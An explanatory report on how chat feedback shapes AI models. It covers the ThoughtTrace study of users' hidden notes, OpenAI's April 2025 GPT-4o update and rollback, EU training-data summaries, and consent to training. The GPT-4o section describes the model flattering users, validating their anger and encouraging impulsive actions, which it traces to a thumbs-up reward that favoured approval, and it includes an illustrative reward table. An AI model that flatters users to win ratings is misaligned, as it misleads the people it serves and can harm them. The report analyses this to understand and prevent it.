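A chat log can't show whether a user who wrote nothing critical was satisfied. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had users record their thoughts as they chatted. They recruited 1,058 people on Prolific, and each did two tasks of their own choosing, with up to ten minutes for each. While chatting with one of 20 models, participants wrote notes hidden from the model about why they had sent a message or what they thought of a response. The study collected 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations, the same conversations that Phan and colleagues used to train their simulated user.

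In the researchers' main example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. According to the note, they have little experience of travelling abroad and are anxious about it. The assistant gives a standard checklist, which the user privately finds generic because it ignores the conference they are going to. In their next message, they just ask for a structured breakdown, so a developer reading the log would see a request for better formatting.

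The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations showed only 450. Most users kept working on the task whether or not they liked the last response, so continuing a conversation is not a reliable sign of approval. Users mostly left their approval unstated too. It made up 72% of the reactions in the notes, far more than the share of WildChat messages that contain praise, although WildChat's users were talking to older models.

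A model can't easily fill in what is missing. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to guess the notes by reading the conversation, and another model scored the guesses for closeness from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could usually see the user's next message when guessing a reaction. This is direct evidence that people have preferences that chat logs don't capture and that models don't recover by reading them.

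To find out whether those preferences are useful for training, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model revise unsatisfactory answers, guided either by users' messages or by their notes, and trained it on the results with DPO. These are its win rates on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, after a correction for style:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Revisions guided by WildChat messages | 41.5% |
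| Revisions guided by ThoughtTrace messages | 43.6% |
| Revisions guided by ThoughtTrace notes | 48.1% |

Messages alone produced most of the improvement. Notes did 4.5 points better, but they also revealed more than twice as many answers to revise, so the advantage may come as much from the amount of data as from the content of the notes.

Having to write down a reaction can also change it. Jin and colleagues warn that expecting to explain themselves may lead people to form sharper opinions. Even a private note records what someone thinks within moments of reading an answer.

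### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape ChatGPT when it released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and its own checks that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

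OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explained that OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

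A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus some multiple of a score that predicts thumbs:

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with thumbs at a quarter weight | Total with thumbs at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

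Training favours the honest answer at a quarter weight but the flattering one at full weight, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or publicly test each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

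OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. If users give flattering answers higher ratings during training, they will tend to rate the flattering model higher in an A/B test too.

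Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behavior, warned that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI chose to follow the positive metrics over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

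### Approval now and endorsement later

Suppose someone has written a furious message to their sister and asks an assistant whether it is fair. If the assistant calls the message brave and honest, the user may well give it a thumbs-up. A week after sending the message, the same user may wish the assistant had suggested waiting a day. Both reactions are real preferences, but a rating given during the conversation records only the first.

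OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which is harder than its promise suggests. Frequent return visits could mean that an assistant gives good advice or that people enjoy its praise. A developer could ask users a month later whether an answer had helped, but few would reply, and the outcome would also depend on luck and on what else the users had done.

Until developers can reliably measure whether users later endorse a response, they have to rely partly on their own view of what is good for users. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the expert testers' role was to apply it. This is a reasonable check on ratings, but it lets the developer decide which of its users' preferences to follow. The GPT-4o episode is therefore weak evidence that more feedback from real people automatically produces a model that better reflects what they want.

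### What developers disclose about their data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data and synthetic data among the sources the summary must cover. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

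| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or send as feedback; employees' use of internal models | Chats with Gemini Apps, among other products |
| Data made by people for training | Work by vendors and experienced professionals | Preference data, with no source given | Human preference data; some data from its own workforce |
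| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models | From several kinds of model, including unreleased Anthropic ones | From Gemini 3 models and fine-tuned internal ones |

All three companies use all three sources, but none says how much of each it uses or how each affects the model. System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, can be just as general. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a proprietary mix of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. OpenAI's gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's gets a C and a D+, and Google's gets a C+ and a C.

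### Consent and opting out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six developers and reports that all six train on users' chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out.

Users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls in Settings, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. This applies only to new conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that the company doesn't train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on data from business customers and its API. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

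Anthropic used to train on chats mainly when users switched the option on. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* reports that the terms changed on September 25, 2025 to allow training unless the user turns the setting off. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic uses conversations that users report through its feedback tools or that it flags for safety review, according to the policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026). Users of Google's assistant can stop training on their conversations by turning off Gemini Apps Activity, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

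Leaving a setting at its default is weak evidence of consent, because many people never look for it. Conversations can also contain information about people who never agreed to its use, such as a colleague whose email a user pastes in. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, which lowers the privacy risk but does not obtain those people's consent.

These rules also affect what models can learn from the data. If someone opts out of OpenAI's training but still rates responses with a thumbs up or down, the company may use the conversations they rated but not their other new ones. This adds to the bias towards people who give ratings and moments that prompt them. Because OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, its conversation data probably under-represents work inside companies. That may be one reason it also pays professionals to create examples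 of such work.
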